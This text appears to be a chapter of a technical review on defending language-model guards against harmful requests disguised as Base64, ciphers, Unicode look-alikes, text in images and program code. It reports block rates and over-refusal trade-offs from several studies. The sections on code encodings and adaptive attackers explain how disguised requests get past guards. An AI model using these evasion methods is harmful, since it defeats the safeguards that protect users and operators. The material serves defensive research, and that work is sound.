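DecipherGuard blocked 98.74 per cent of harmful prompts encoded in Base64, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64 per cent of the same prompts in plaintext. Even a perfect decoder cannot make an unchanged guard perform better than it does on plaintext, so DecipherGuard's fine-tuning must also have contributed.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the guard, a model with 8 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, in this case about 4 million. Training took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. Every training example was an attack prompt labelled "unsafe". They tested the decoder and the fine-tuning separately on all ten disguises.

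| System | Block rate on attack prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% |
| With the decoder | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

The decoder gained only 18.58 points across the ten disguises because seven of them gave it nothing to decode. If it left those seven unchanged, the whole gain came from Base64, Caesar and Zulu, whose average block rate must have risen from 13 to about 75 per cent. That is close to the guard's 82 per cent on plaintext, so the decoder would have recovered most of the blocking that those three disguises had prevented.

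Fine-tuning achieved more overall, and Yang and colleagues call it the more important component. Without the decoder, the fine-tuned guard blocked an average of 92.31 per cent of test prompts. Each of the ten disguises supplied a tenth of the prompts, so even if the guard blocked every prompt in the other eight, it must have blocked at least 61 per cent of those in Base64 and Caesar. The original guard had blocked under 5 per cent of the prompts in those two encodings.

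The guard more likely learned to label anything that looks like Base64 or a Caesar shift "unsafe" than to decode it, since every such text in its training data carried that label. The data contained only about 188 examples of each encoding, which seems too few to learn to read both. Zhang and colleagues also found that the general-purpose model behind Llama Guard 3 could not decode at least one Caesar shift at all. A guard that relies on appearance would also block harmless text in Base64, such as a cake recipe.

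There is some evidence that the guard also learned about content. It blocks 98.74 per cent of the harmful requests that were in Base64, and it cannot be reacting to the encoding because the decoder has already turned them into ordinary English. It also did not start blocking everything, since false alarms on the 2,000 harmless prompts rose only from 0.13 to 1.12 per cent. However, it may have recognised particular requests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same requests appear in both the training and test data under different disguises. If they split the prompts in each disguise at random and independently, about 61 per cent of the test prompts (1 − 0.9⁹) had a counterpart in the training data.

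The evaluation cannot show whether content or format mattered more, because Yang and colleagues trained on all ten disguises and used only plain-English harmless prompts. They list both gaps as limitations. They could easily have added Base64 versions of the same 2,000 harmless prompts. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) gives examples that pair encoded attacks with harmless texts such as "Hello World" in Base64.

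These gaps may also make the decoder look less useful than it is. Adding it to the fine-tuned guard raised the block rate by only 1.74 points, but the test left out harmless users who send encoded text. If the fine-tuned guard does react to the look of Base64, the decoder mainly benefits these users, because it lets the guard classify their text in plain English. The decoder also works with any guard, needs no training, and lets an operator inspect exactly what it passed on.

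### Finding Base64 inside a message

As described, DecipherGuard's Base64 step tries to decode the whole message. But real messages often mix plain and encoded text, as when someone asks in English what a pasted string means. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) searches for encoded stretches within a message, decodes them and adds the marker "DECODED". A 33-million-parameter model then turns the message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the request is harmful. The system blocks anything that scores 0.25 or more.

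On 100 harmful prompts in Base64, Reflex-Guard blocked all 100 with the decoding step and 7 without it. Decoding raised the average estimated probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.63. The classifier's training prompts came from general collections of harmful and harmless requests and included no set of Base64 attacks, so it had less opportunity than DecipherGuard's guard to learn to treat Base64 itself as a sign of harm. The jump from 7 to 100 is therefore fairly good evidence that decoding the text made the difference. The preprocessing took under 0.1 milliseconds of the roughly 40 to 50 milliseconds that the faster versions of the system needed in total.

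It is less clear how often ordinary users' harmless prompts would be flagged. Ahmed and colleagues tested no harmless Base64, and their figures for harmless plaintext are hard to reconcile. The precision they report for their main classifier implies about 120 false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts, but they also write that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, which would mean no false alarms.

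Their rule for spotting Base64 is also too loose as printed. It matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters. The word "good" passes, though it decodes to three bytes that are not valid text. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a text must exceed a minimum length, consist largely of Base64 characters and decode successfully. Ordinary English usually meets the second condition too, so mainly the other two rule it out.

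A decoder that requires a longer match before decoding Base64 will corrupt fewer ordinary messages, but it will overlook short encoded words. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, 95 stand for printable characters in ASCII, the basic code for English text. If the decoded bytes were random, four characters of ordinary text mistaken for Base64 would yield three printable bytes with probability (95/256)³, or about 1 in 20. Sixteen characters would yield twelve printable bytes about once in 150,000 attempts. These figures are rough because English words do not decode to random bytes.

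A decoder can also keep the original text alongside its output, so the guard can still check the original if the decoding is wrong. The rule-based filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) decodes seven encodings, including Base64, ROT13 and hexadecimal. It then produces four versions of each input and searches all of them for 93 suspicious patterns. But each added version gives a harmless message another chance to trigger a false alarm.

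Ahmed and colleagues recommend that a slower language model or a human reviewer check requests that score near the threshold. When no fixed program covers an encoding, some systems use a language model to decode it, as *Blind, Not Weak* does.

### Undoing surface changes with Unicode normalisation

Surface changes such as full-width letters and invisible characters are easier to undo than ciphers. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, there are often several ways to write the same letter. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a combining accent. Normalisation converts such variants to one form. *TokSuite* (2025) describes the main forms: NFD splits characters into letters and marks, NFC joins them again, and NFKC also replaces variants such as full-width letters with their standard equivalents.

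None of the Unicode normalisation forms turns a Cyrillic "е" into a Latin "e", because Unicode defines them as separate letters. *Stringalign* (2026) notes that Unicode instead publishes lists of such confusable characters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test in which look-alike letters fooled a detector of machine-written text 41 per cent of the time, both before and after NFKC was applied. The remedy was a lookup table that replaces common look-alikes with Latin letters.

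A complete cleaning program therefore needs several steps, and each can damage some ordinary text.

| Surface change | Step that undoes it | What the step can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | NFKC | 10² becomes 102 |
| Combining marks | Split the characters, then delete the marks | résumé becomes resume |
| Look-alike letters | Lookup table | Russian and Greek words |
| Zero-width characters | Delete invisible format characters | Persian spelling, joined emoji |
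| Invisible "tag" characters | Delete them or map them back to letters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of machine-written text, cleans up look-alikes first, then combining marks, then invisible characters, with negligible extra computation. It works best when it trains on uncleaned text and cleans only the text it judges, because cleaning the training data removes the disguised examples it learns from. The same may be true of guards, but this would need testing.

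An operator can limit the damage from cleaning by giving the cleaned copy only to the guard and letting the target model read the original. This is risky if the cleaning deletes anything. Tag characters, which are invisible to human readers, can spell out a whole request. If the cleaning program deletes them, the guard approves an empty message while the target model may still read the hidden request. The program should either map the tags back to ordinary letters for the guard or delete them from both copies.

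Zhang and colleagues' results show roughly how much cleaning can help on English text. WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters, but it blocked 99 of the same requests in plaintext, the form that NFKC would recover. It also blocked 45 of 100 harmless plaintext requests on related topics, so after cleaning, users who write harmless requests in full-width letters would face false alarms too.

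### The cost of nested encodings

A decoder that handles single encodings can still fail on text that has been encoded more than once. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner that catches look-alike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters but needs an extra decoding step for Base64 and URL encoding. The paper does not test nested encodings. To catch them, the scanner would have to apply each decoder repeatedly until the text stopped changing, and check the result after every decoding.

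The most thorough approach would try every decoder on every result. With one decoder for each of Zhang and colleagues' 19 encodings and up to three layers, that gives

19 + 19² + 19³ = 19 + 361 + 6,859 = 7,239

candidate texts for each message. Ahmed and colleagues cite 255 milliseconds for one check by Llama Guard 2. At that speed, checking the candidates one after another would take about 31 minutes. False alarms would also multiply. If each candidate had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering one, the guard would block more than 99.9 per cent of harmless messages.

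Most of these attempts are pointless. A hexadecimal decoder can't decode text full of the letter z, and deleting zero-width characters changes nothing if the text has none. On a message of ordinary letters and spaces, only seven of the 19 decoders would change anything: ROT13, the two Caesar shifts, Atbash, Vigenère and the two reversals. Applying up to three layers of these gives 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 candidates. Many are duplicates; for example, applying ROT13 twice restores the original.

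The decoder can safely discard a branch only when the format rules out the encoding or when it has seen the same text before. Dropping every result that doesn't look like English would cut the number of branches further, but at the intermediate layers it would also remove correct results such as "Uryyb", which looks like nonsense until ROT13 turns it into "Hello".

Malware analysts face the same problem with disguised program code. The decoder in *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares code for malware detection, decodes the patterns it recognises and repeats until it finds no more or reaches a set limit. In one example, the first round joins pieces of code into a Base64 string and the second decodes it. The work grows with the number of layers present, not the number of possible combinations. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) describes a broader search that stops at four layers, removes duplicates,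 and limits the size of each decoded text and the number of matches per decoder.

This kind of recognition works well for Base64, which has a distinctive format, and less well for letter ciphers, which don't. Any limit on how many layers the decoder undoes will also leave some texts only partly decoded. An operator can run the characters-per-token filter on whatever remains when the decoder stops, and send it to the stricter check if it still breaks into unusually short tokens. That check will also receive encrypted and compressed data, most of it harmless, which none of the decoders can turn into readable text.

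## Using a language model to decode any request before the check

The fixed decoders described above cannot handle set theory, classical Chinese or writing inside a picture, but a language model can attempt any of them. *Blind, Not Weak*, a study from July 2026, tests a defence in which the target model decodes the request before the guard checks it. In principle, the guard can then check anything the target can read, as the theory of general defences requires.

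### From picture to verdict

Suppose a user uploads a picture of the words "Let S be the set of steps for baking bread. Describe each element of S." The pipeline handles it as follows.

1. The target model copies out all the text in the picture and adds one sentence about anything else it shows. The pipeline skips this step for messages without a picture.
2. The pipeline joins the transcript to whatever the user typed. The target model then restates the request in one or two plain sentences, under instructions not to answer it. A good restatement here would be "Explain how to bake bread."
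3. A guard reads the restatement and blocks the message if it finds the request harmful.
4. In an optional extra check, the guard also reads the joined text from before the restatement. A harmful verdict on either version blocks the message.
5. If the message passes, the target model answers the original, encoded version.

The defence needs no training and works with any guard. A poor restatement can lead the guard to the wrong verdict, but it cannot worsen the answer to a harmless question, because the target model never answers the restatement. The pipeline called the target model about 2.2 times as often as a guard alone did. It took 1.9 times as long, or 2.2 times as long with the extra check.

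The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and wrote each in eleven encodings. Five are text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and program code. The other six put text in an image, for example as a flowchart, in faint letters, or scattered over a grid among unrelated questions. The target models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, two small open models that read both text and images. Four of the five guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, read only text. The fifth, GuardReasoner-VL, also reads images. To measure over-refusal, the researchers sent each of 300 harmless but harmful-sounding questions from OR-Bench-Hard once as text and once as an image.

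### Why average success rates mislead

The study's main measure is the ensemble attack success rate. Let B be the set of harmful requests and A the set of encodings, and let s_a(b) be 1 if encoding a gets a harmful answer to request b and 0 if it does not. Then

ASR_ens = (1/|B|) × Σ_{b in B} max_{a in A} s_a(b).

The maximum is 1 as soon as any encoding works on that request.

Without a guard, at least one of the eleven encodings worked on 89 per cent of the requests to Qwen2.5-VL and 94 per cent of those to InternVL3. Llama Guard 3, the best single guard for both models, lowered these figures to 66 and 82 per cent. The average success rate per encoding was 17 to 20 per cent, about a quarter of the rate at which at least one encoding worked.

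The gap between the two measures depends on whether the encodings succeed on the same requests. With Llama Guard 3 protecting Qwen2.5-VL, the most successful encoding worked on 36 per cent of requests. If the others had worked only on those same requests, the ensemble rate would also have been 36 per cent. If all eleven had succeeded independently at their measured rates, it would have been about 89 per cent. The actual rate was 66 per cent, so even if an operator blocked one encoding completely, many requests would still succeed with the others.

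### Giving the guard new text and rewording old text

A text-only guard cannot read a request inside an image. The pipeline gives the guard text from the image, but it also rewords that text. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers gave WildGuard different versions of the same image requests and counted how many it blocked.

| What WildGuard read | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
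|---|---|---|
| Only the text typed beside the image | 9% | 0% |
| An exact transcript of the image | 92% | 69% |
| The transcript, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| The transcript, restated as a plain request | 69% | 48% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the transcript. WildGuard blocked fewer harmful requests when given either kind of rewording than when given the exact text, partly because the rewordings lost detail. The transcripts contained about 80 per cent of the important words in the original request, the plain restatements 40 per cent and the undecoded rewordings 25 per cent. The undecoded rewordings were meant to isolate the effect of style, but they dropped so much content that they probably make rewording look worse than it has to be. This control failed altogether on InternVL3, whose undecoded rewordings kept slightly more of the request than its plain restatements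 did.

Restating helps more with text encodings, where the guard already receives the message but may fail to decode it. Restating raised WildGuard's block rate from 54 to 92 per cent for set theory, from 29 to 83 for formal logic and from 20 to 46 for classical Chinese. An operator could therefore give the guard exact transcripts of images and restate only encoded text, but dropping the restatement for images increased over-refusal on them from 57 to 76 per cent with WildGuard.

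The effect of the transcript on harmless users varied widely between guards.

| Guard, with Qwen2.5-VL | Extra harmful image requests blocked (points) | Extra harmless image requests blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 17 | 28 |

For every 1,000 harmless image requests of this kind, the transcript would lead Llama Guard 3 to block 90 more and WildGuard 690 more. The increase would be much smaller for ordinary traffic, since these questions were chosen to sound harmful. The difference between the guards is consistent with the earlier tests on plaintext, where WildGuard blocked about twice as many harmless requests as Llama Guard 3.

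GuardReasoner-VL gained least from the transcripts because it could already read the images. It still improved, which suggests that a transcript is easier to judge than an image.

### Why program code gets past the decoder

The pipeline handled program code worst of all the encodings. The guards blocked 97.4 per cent of the harmful requests in plaintext but only 43.4 per cent of the same requests inside a programming task. Llama Guard 3 was the exception, blocking 94 per cent of both. But after the target model had restated the programming tasks in prose, Llama Guard 3 blocked only 21 per cent of them with Qwen2.5-VL as the target and 12 per cent with InternVL3.

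In these tasks, the program handles the words of the request as data. The model's summary describes the program's structure, for instance as a function that joins words into a sentence, but leaves out the sentence's content. The guard therefore receives what looks like an ordinary programming question. The target still receives the original program, so it can put the sentence together and answer it.

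With Llama Guard 3, this effect was so large that adding the decoder made the whole system less safe. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rate for program code rose from 2 to 49 per cent, and the ensemble rate rose from 66 to 78 per cent. The optional check of the original text largely fixes this, because the guard receives the code again.

Llama Guard 3 does well on code partly because it tends to block requests in that format, even harmless ones. It blocked 10 per cent of harmless requests in plaintext but 61 per cent when the researchers put them in the same kind of program. It caught as many harmful requests as before, so its harm gap, the difference between its block rates for harmful and harmless requests, shrank from 84 to 33 points. A programmer would notice the extra blocks on harmless requests.

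WildGuard started from a lower rate, blocking 28 per cent of the code requests before decoding and 27 per cent after. The researchers first thought that decoding removed warning signs for WildGuard too, but they withdrew that explanation after correcting their version of the code encoding and repeating the test.

The code results also expose a gap in the argument for using the target as its own decoder, because a model can act on a request that it fails to restate. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-VL gave harmful answers to 59 per cent of the code requests, but a separate judge found that only 4 per cent of its restatements matched the original request. Across all eleven encodings, 42 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's restatements and 51 per cent of InternVL3's matched. Many of those that did not match were still useful. Only 18 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's restatements of formal logic matched, yet WildGuard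 blocked 83 per cent of those requests, presumably because the restatements kept the topic even when they lost details.

### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell shows the ensemble attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate. With no defence, these were 89 and 26 per cent.

| Guard | Guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and the extra check |
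|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |
| WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |

The extra check lowered the ensemble rate for every guard on both target models, by 7 to 29 points. Eight of these ten reductions remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, while none of the ten changes from decoding alone did. This difference is almost entirely due to program code. On the other ten encodings, decoding gave a significant improvement in nine of the ten cases and the extra check in only two. Decoding therefore works against most of the encodings tested, but an attacker who can choose among all eleven can use the one where it fails. This supports adding a tailored defence against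 code to the general one.

The study's headline limit is that none of its 30 configurations had an ensemble rate of 40 per cent or less with over-refusal below 70 per cent. The over-refusal condition made no difference, because the lowest ensemble rate at any level of over-refusal was WildGuard's 43 per cent. The researchers say they chose the 40 per cent line to describe the gap in their results, not in advance. With a limit of 50 per cent on both measures, Llama Guard 3 with the extra check qualifies on Qwen2.5-VL, with an ensemble rate of 49 per cent and over-refusal of 36 per cent, but about half of the harmful requests still get through in some encoding.

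Adjusting how readily the guards block did not remove the trade-off. Even with over-refusal of up to 60 per cent allowed, no guard on its own could reach an ensemble rate below 56 per cent.

Over-refusal in these results includes refusals by the target model. InternVL3 refused about 60 per cent of the harmless test questions without a guard, so no guard could have brought its total below that without changing the model's own behaviour. The increase over the undefended model is a fairer measure of how much over-refusal a defence adds. With decoding and the extra check on Qwen2.5-VL, the increase was 10 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 57 for WildGuard.

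### Rewriting the request that the target answers

The decoding pipeline rewrites only the guard's copy of a request, whereas an older family of defences rewrites the copy sent to the target model. This can destroy the disguise before the request reaches the target, even if no guard has recognised it, but users with harmless requests also get answers to something other than what they wrote.

In the simplest version, paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the prompt in other words and the target answers the new version. This can break a string of gibberish that works only when every character is in place, but a faithful paraphrase of a fluent prompt may keep the deceptive part. If the paraphrasing model decodes an encoded request into plain English, the target's safety training has a better chance of working, but copying the encoding unchanged provides no protection.

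Smoothing makes several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. *SmoothLLM* (2023) draws N altered copies Q₁ to Q_N and sends each to the target model. Let JB be 1 for a reply that gives in to a harmful request and 0 for one that does not. The vote is

V = 1 if (1/N) × Σ JB(LLM(Q_j)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise,

where γ is a threshold, for example one half. The system then returns a reply that agrees with the vote.

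SmoothLLM makes random changes to characters, which do not suit encoded text well. If a random change turns the G in "SGVsbG8=" into an H, the string decodes to "Hullo" instead of "Hello", which a reader can still understand. Other changes do more damage, but each Base64 character carries only six bits, so replacing one affects at most two letters of a plain English message. A few replacements may therefore leave a long request readable, and enough replacements to make it unreadable would also ruin a programmer's harmless Base64.

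*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random changes with seven kinds of rewrite by a language model. The method, SemanticSmooth, can correct spelling, change verbs to the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate into French, summarise, paraphrase or reformat the prompt. A small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt and tends to pick light changes for harmless prompts and summaries for suspicious ones.

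Ji and colleagues tested three automated attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open model. Without a defence, each attack succeeded on all 50 test requests. SemanticSmooth reduced the success rates to 2, 20 and 26 per cent. Two of the attacks were also adapted to the defence, and these versions succeeded 34 and 42 per cent of the time. On harmless tasks, the model followed slightly fewer instructions correctly with the defence, 44.2 per cent compared with 46.8 per cent without it. None of the attacks used an encoding such as Base64 or set theory, so the results do not show whether the network would select the right rewrite for an encoded request.

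Voting can also work against the defender. If each of five copies independently has a 30 per cent chance of giving a harmful reply, a majority will be harmful about 16 per cent of the time. If each copy's chance is 60 per cent, the figure rises to 68 per cent. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only if the rewrites already break most attacks.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes another defence, in which a second model reads the target's answer and guesses what request could have produced it. The target then receives the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original request too. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged. Despite the name "backtranslation", the method does not translate between languages.

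A bad guess could lead to the refusal of a harmless request. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how probable the original answer would be if the guess S′ were right. For the first N tokens O₁ to O_N of the answer, the score is

l = (1/N) × Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁),

and the system ignores the guess if l is below a threshold. On Vicuna-13B, the average quality score for harmless answers was 6.80 out of 10 without the defence, 6.34 with it and 6.11 without this filter. Answering a harmless question took about twice as long as before, or only a fifth longer if the system stopped the second answer after 20 tokens.

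Back-translation stopped 94 per cent of one automated attack's attempts on Vicuna-13B, compared with 8 per cent for the undefended model. When the attack could query the defended system, the figure fell to 56 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that their guessing model may not cope with ciphers. This should matter most when the answer is also in cipher. If someone sends a request in Base64 and gets an answer in English, the guessing model can work from the answer without decoding anything.

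### Combining decoding with smoothing

*Blind, Not Weak* tested SemanticSmooth on its own, using five summaries of each prompt and leaving images unchanged, and found that it did poorly. On Qwen2.5-VL, the ensemble rate fell only from 89 to 81 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement came from program code, where the success rate fell from 59 to 2 per cent because a summary of a program is no longer a program, so the target had nothing to complete. The grid encoding's success rate rose from 34 to 51 per cent, perhaps because of the voting effect.

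Using ten summaries instead of five lowered the average success rate per encoding from 23.5 to 22.0 per cent, while the ensemble rate went from 81 to 83 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the extra summaries helped.

SemanticSmooth stops the code requests that the decoder misses, and the decoder covers images that SemanticSmooth leaves alone, so the researchers combined them. WildGuard first checked the restated and original text, and SemanticSmooth then answered whatever passed. The ensemble rate fell from 43 to 30 per cent, below all 30 of the main configurations, while over-refusal was 84 per cent, about the same as without SemanticSmooth. However, the researchers tested only one guard and one target model, and the drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same system,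 which was up to 10 points.

The unchanged over-refusal figure probably understates the effect on harmless users, because it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. When Ji and colleagues used summaries for every prompt, the share of instructions that Vicuna-13B followed correctly fell from 46.8 to 29.1 per cent. If someone asks for help with a long program, for example, the summary may omit the line with the bug. SemanticSmooth also needs five answers from the target model for each prompt that reaches it, plus ten calls to smaller models for the summaries and votes.

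### New encodings, persistent attackers and larger decoders

The study provides some evidence that decoding also works on unfamiliar image formats. The researchers added four of the image encodings about six weeks after fixing the instructions for transcribing and restating. On those four alone, decoding significantly lowered the ensemble rate for eight of the ten combinations of guard and target model. It did equally well on the two original image encodings.

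There was no similar test for text. The restating instruction lists set theory, formal logic, code and rare languages as examples of what the model might find, which covers four of the five text encodings in the study. A new text encoding might do better or worse.

Results also depend on how the instructions are worded. The researchers compared three versions that asked for the same thing, testing them on nine of the encodings with WildGuard and without the extra check. The ensemble rates were 45, 28 and 39 per cent, and over-refusal was 64, 79 and 76 per cent. The second version had the lowest ensemble rate, but it increased WildGuard's block rate more on harmless requests (23 points) than on harmful ones (13 points). An operator who tuned the wording on harmful requests alone would have picked this version without noticing the increase on harmless ones.

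Tests with fixed encodings also understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal. The researchers built an automated attacker that knew how the pipeline worked and could revise each request up to eight times. With decoding but no extra check, the attacker got harmful answers to 31 per cent of requests in one run and 38 per cent in another, compared with 7 per cent for a single attempt of the same kind. The extra check reduced the rate of harmful answers to 25 per cent. Without the extra check, the attacker got some answer to 94 per cent of requests, but many of the revised requests had become harmless.

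The ensemble rates may be disappointing because a model with 7 billion weights is a weak decoder. To test this, the researchers gave the restating step to Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, and kept Qwen2.5-VL for the transcription and the final answer. They first confirmed that the larger model would restate harmful requests, which it did in all 40 trials. The comparison covers nine encodings, leaving out program code and one of the image formats, and includes the extra check.

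| Guard and measure | 7B decoder | 70B decoder |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, ensemble rate | 12% | 19% |
| WildGuard, over-refusal | 84% | 88% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, ensemble rate | 32% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, over-refusal | 87% | 90% |

With GuardReasoner-VL, the larger decoder cut the ensemble rate over the image encodings from 25 to 5 per cent, almost entirely by finding the real request in the grid. Over the text encodings, the rate rose from 14 to 25 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers do not explain the rise, but a more fluent model may write a tidier restatement, which the guard is less likely to flag. The experiment leaves out code, the encoding that did most to keep the ensemble rate high, so it does not show whether a better decoder would solve the main problem.

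The study also provides little evidence about Base64 and ciphers on frontier models. Neither of its small target models could restate any Base64 request correctly, and they almost never gave harmful answers to Base64 requests. A stronger target can read more ciphers, which makes it both more vulnerable to encoded requests and better at decoding them. These targets were too weak to show which effect is larger. All five guards read only requests, so the success rates include harmful answers that a guard on the reply might have stopped.

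## Training a model to refuse whatever the encoding

A developer who controls the target model can train it to refuse a harmful request in Base64 just as it does in English, whereas the defences described so far leave the model unchanged. If encoded requests succeed because of mismatched generalisation, adding them to safety training should help. This training also avoids the need for an extra program or second model once the system is in use. But a model trained on ten encodings may learn to refuse harmful requests only in those ten, or it may learn to refuse anything that looks unusual.

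### Average and worst-case training

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. For encodings, the developer starts with a set D of pairs (x, y), where x is a request in plaintext and y is the right reply: a refusal if x is harmful and an answer if it is harmless. The developer also chooses k encodings, f₁ to f_k. For a model with weights θ, the loss on one encoded request is

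ℓ(θ; fᵢ(x), y) = −log P_θ(y | fᵢ(x)),

which is small when the model gives the right reply a high probability. The average-loss objective is to find the weights that minimise

(1/|D|) × Σ_{(x,y) in D} (1/k) × Σᵢ ℓ(θ; fᵢ(x), y).

The worst-case objective counts only the encoding that gives the highest loss on each request:

(1/|D|) × Σ_{(x,y) in D} maxᵢ ℓ(θ; fᵢ(x), y).

The two can favour different models. For example, suppose ten harmful requests are each written in three encodings, and the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a refusal. Model B fails on the same three requests in every encoding, while model C fails on a different three in each encoding.

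| Model | Base64 failures | ROT13 failures | Morse failures | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (same requests) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 (different requests) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The average objective selects model A, even though an attacker who tries Morse code will succeed on six requests out of ten. The worst-case objective selects B. With this simple loss, the worst-case figure is the ensemble attack success rate, so it suits a defender whose opponent can retry a request in another encoding. The maximum applies to each request separately. If the developer instead averaged the losses for each encoding and then took the highest average, B and C would tie at 0.3, even though, for nine of the ten requests, C fails in at least one encoding.

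The objectives also require different amounts of computation. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much computation as calculating the loss. If one loss counts as one unit, the average objective with 19 encodings takes about 57 units per request, because it requires both calculations for every encoding. The worst-case objective takes about 21 units, because it requires 19 losses but only one adjustment. A developer can also draw one encoding at random for each request, which takes about 3 units but approximates only the average objective.

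Worst-case training has a weakness when the list includes a cipher the model cannot read. The loss on harmless requests in that cipher stays high however long training lasts, so these requests keep being selected and the model gets little training on the other encodings. The developer can drop such ciphers from the list or accept "I can't read this" as the right reply to them.

### What image classifiers can and cannot teach

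Researchers in image recognition faced the same choice of objectives several years earlier. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against several kinds of image noise at once, trying both the average and the maximum as objectives. They also proved that, in a simple statistical setting, no classifier can withstand two particular kinds of noise together.

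A numerical example shows why. Suppose a classifier must predict a label, +1 or −1, from one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label. Each weak feature is mostly random but averages 0.05 times the label, so the weak features together also reveal it. One attacker can change a single feature by 2, which is enough to flip the strong one. Another can change every feature by 0.1, which is enough to move the weak average from 0.05 to −0.05, or from −0.05 to 0.05, but not to change the sign of the strong feature.

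Suppose the classifier receives a strong feature of −1 and a weak average of +0.05. Either the label is +1 and the first attacker flipped the strong feature, or the label is −1 and the second attacker shifted the weak features. The input is the same in both cases, so any answer the classifier gives will be wrong in one of them.

The experiments also showed that no model Tramèr and Boneh trained against several kinds of noise was as robust to each kind as a model trained against that kind alone. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against three kinds gave an accuracy of only about 50 per cent under attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improved the search for damaging noise with a method that, at every step, compares the best next change to the noise for each kind and takes the one that raises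 the loss most. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their classifier still got slightly under half of the images right when the attacker could choose among three kinds of noise.

The impossibility proof barely applies to encodings, because it relies on two inputs with different labels becoming identical once altered. Encodings clash like this only if fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x′) for a harmful x and a harmless x′. Single words can coincide, as when "green" in ROT13 becomes the Latin word "terra", but whole sentences almost never will, because an encoding preserves all the information in a text. A language model that could decode every encoding in its training set would therefore face no conflict between them in principle, though it might still have trouble learning them all.

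The search for the worst case also differs. Image noise varies continuously, so training has to search in small steps for the most damaging version. Encodings such as Base64 and Morse code are discrete, so a developer with a list of 19 can try them all. However, an image researcher can define the threat completely, for example as every change up to a given size, while nobody can list every encoding.

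Language models also differ from digit classifiers in that they can refuse every request. A model that does so gives no harmful answers in any encoding, so training on harmful requests alone rewards it fully. A digit classifier that gives the same answer every time, such as "seven", is wrong about nine times in ten.

### Encodings left out of training

In *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse requests in one encoding. The model also refused nearly all harmful requests in three unseen encodings by its second pass through the data, but its acceptance of harmless prompts fell from 93.4 to 1.73 per cent. Good results on unseen encodings therefore mean little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

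A model can reduce its training loss by learning any of several rules. It may learn to refuse text that looks like Base64, which does nothing against Morse code. It may learn to refuse all strange-looking text, which works against almost any cipher but makes the model useless to many programmers. The developer wants it to work out what the text means and judge that, which would work for every encoding the model can read. If the training set pairs every harmful Base64 request with a harmless Base64 request, the first two rules fail on that set because they refuse both. Even then, the model could learn to judge content only when it is in Base64.

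Developers have long concentrated safety training on English, and *Refusal Direction is Universal* (2025) notes that harmful requests in other languages can get past refusal mechanisms that work in English. Safety training on one form of text evidently may not protect against requests in another, even when both are ordinary human languages. Languages are an imperfect comparison for encodings because a model that knows little of a language may comply without giving a useful answer.

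Such failures may occur because the model lacks the knowledge to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, or because it has the knowledge but uses it unreliably. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) investigated this in models trained to refuse directly, which cope badly with unfamiliar attacks. The researchers sampled N replies to each prompt and kept the best. Safety improved markedly as N grew, so the models could often produce a safe reply that they did not give the first time.

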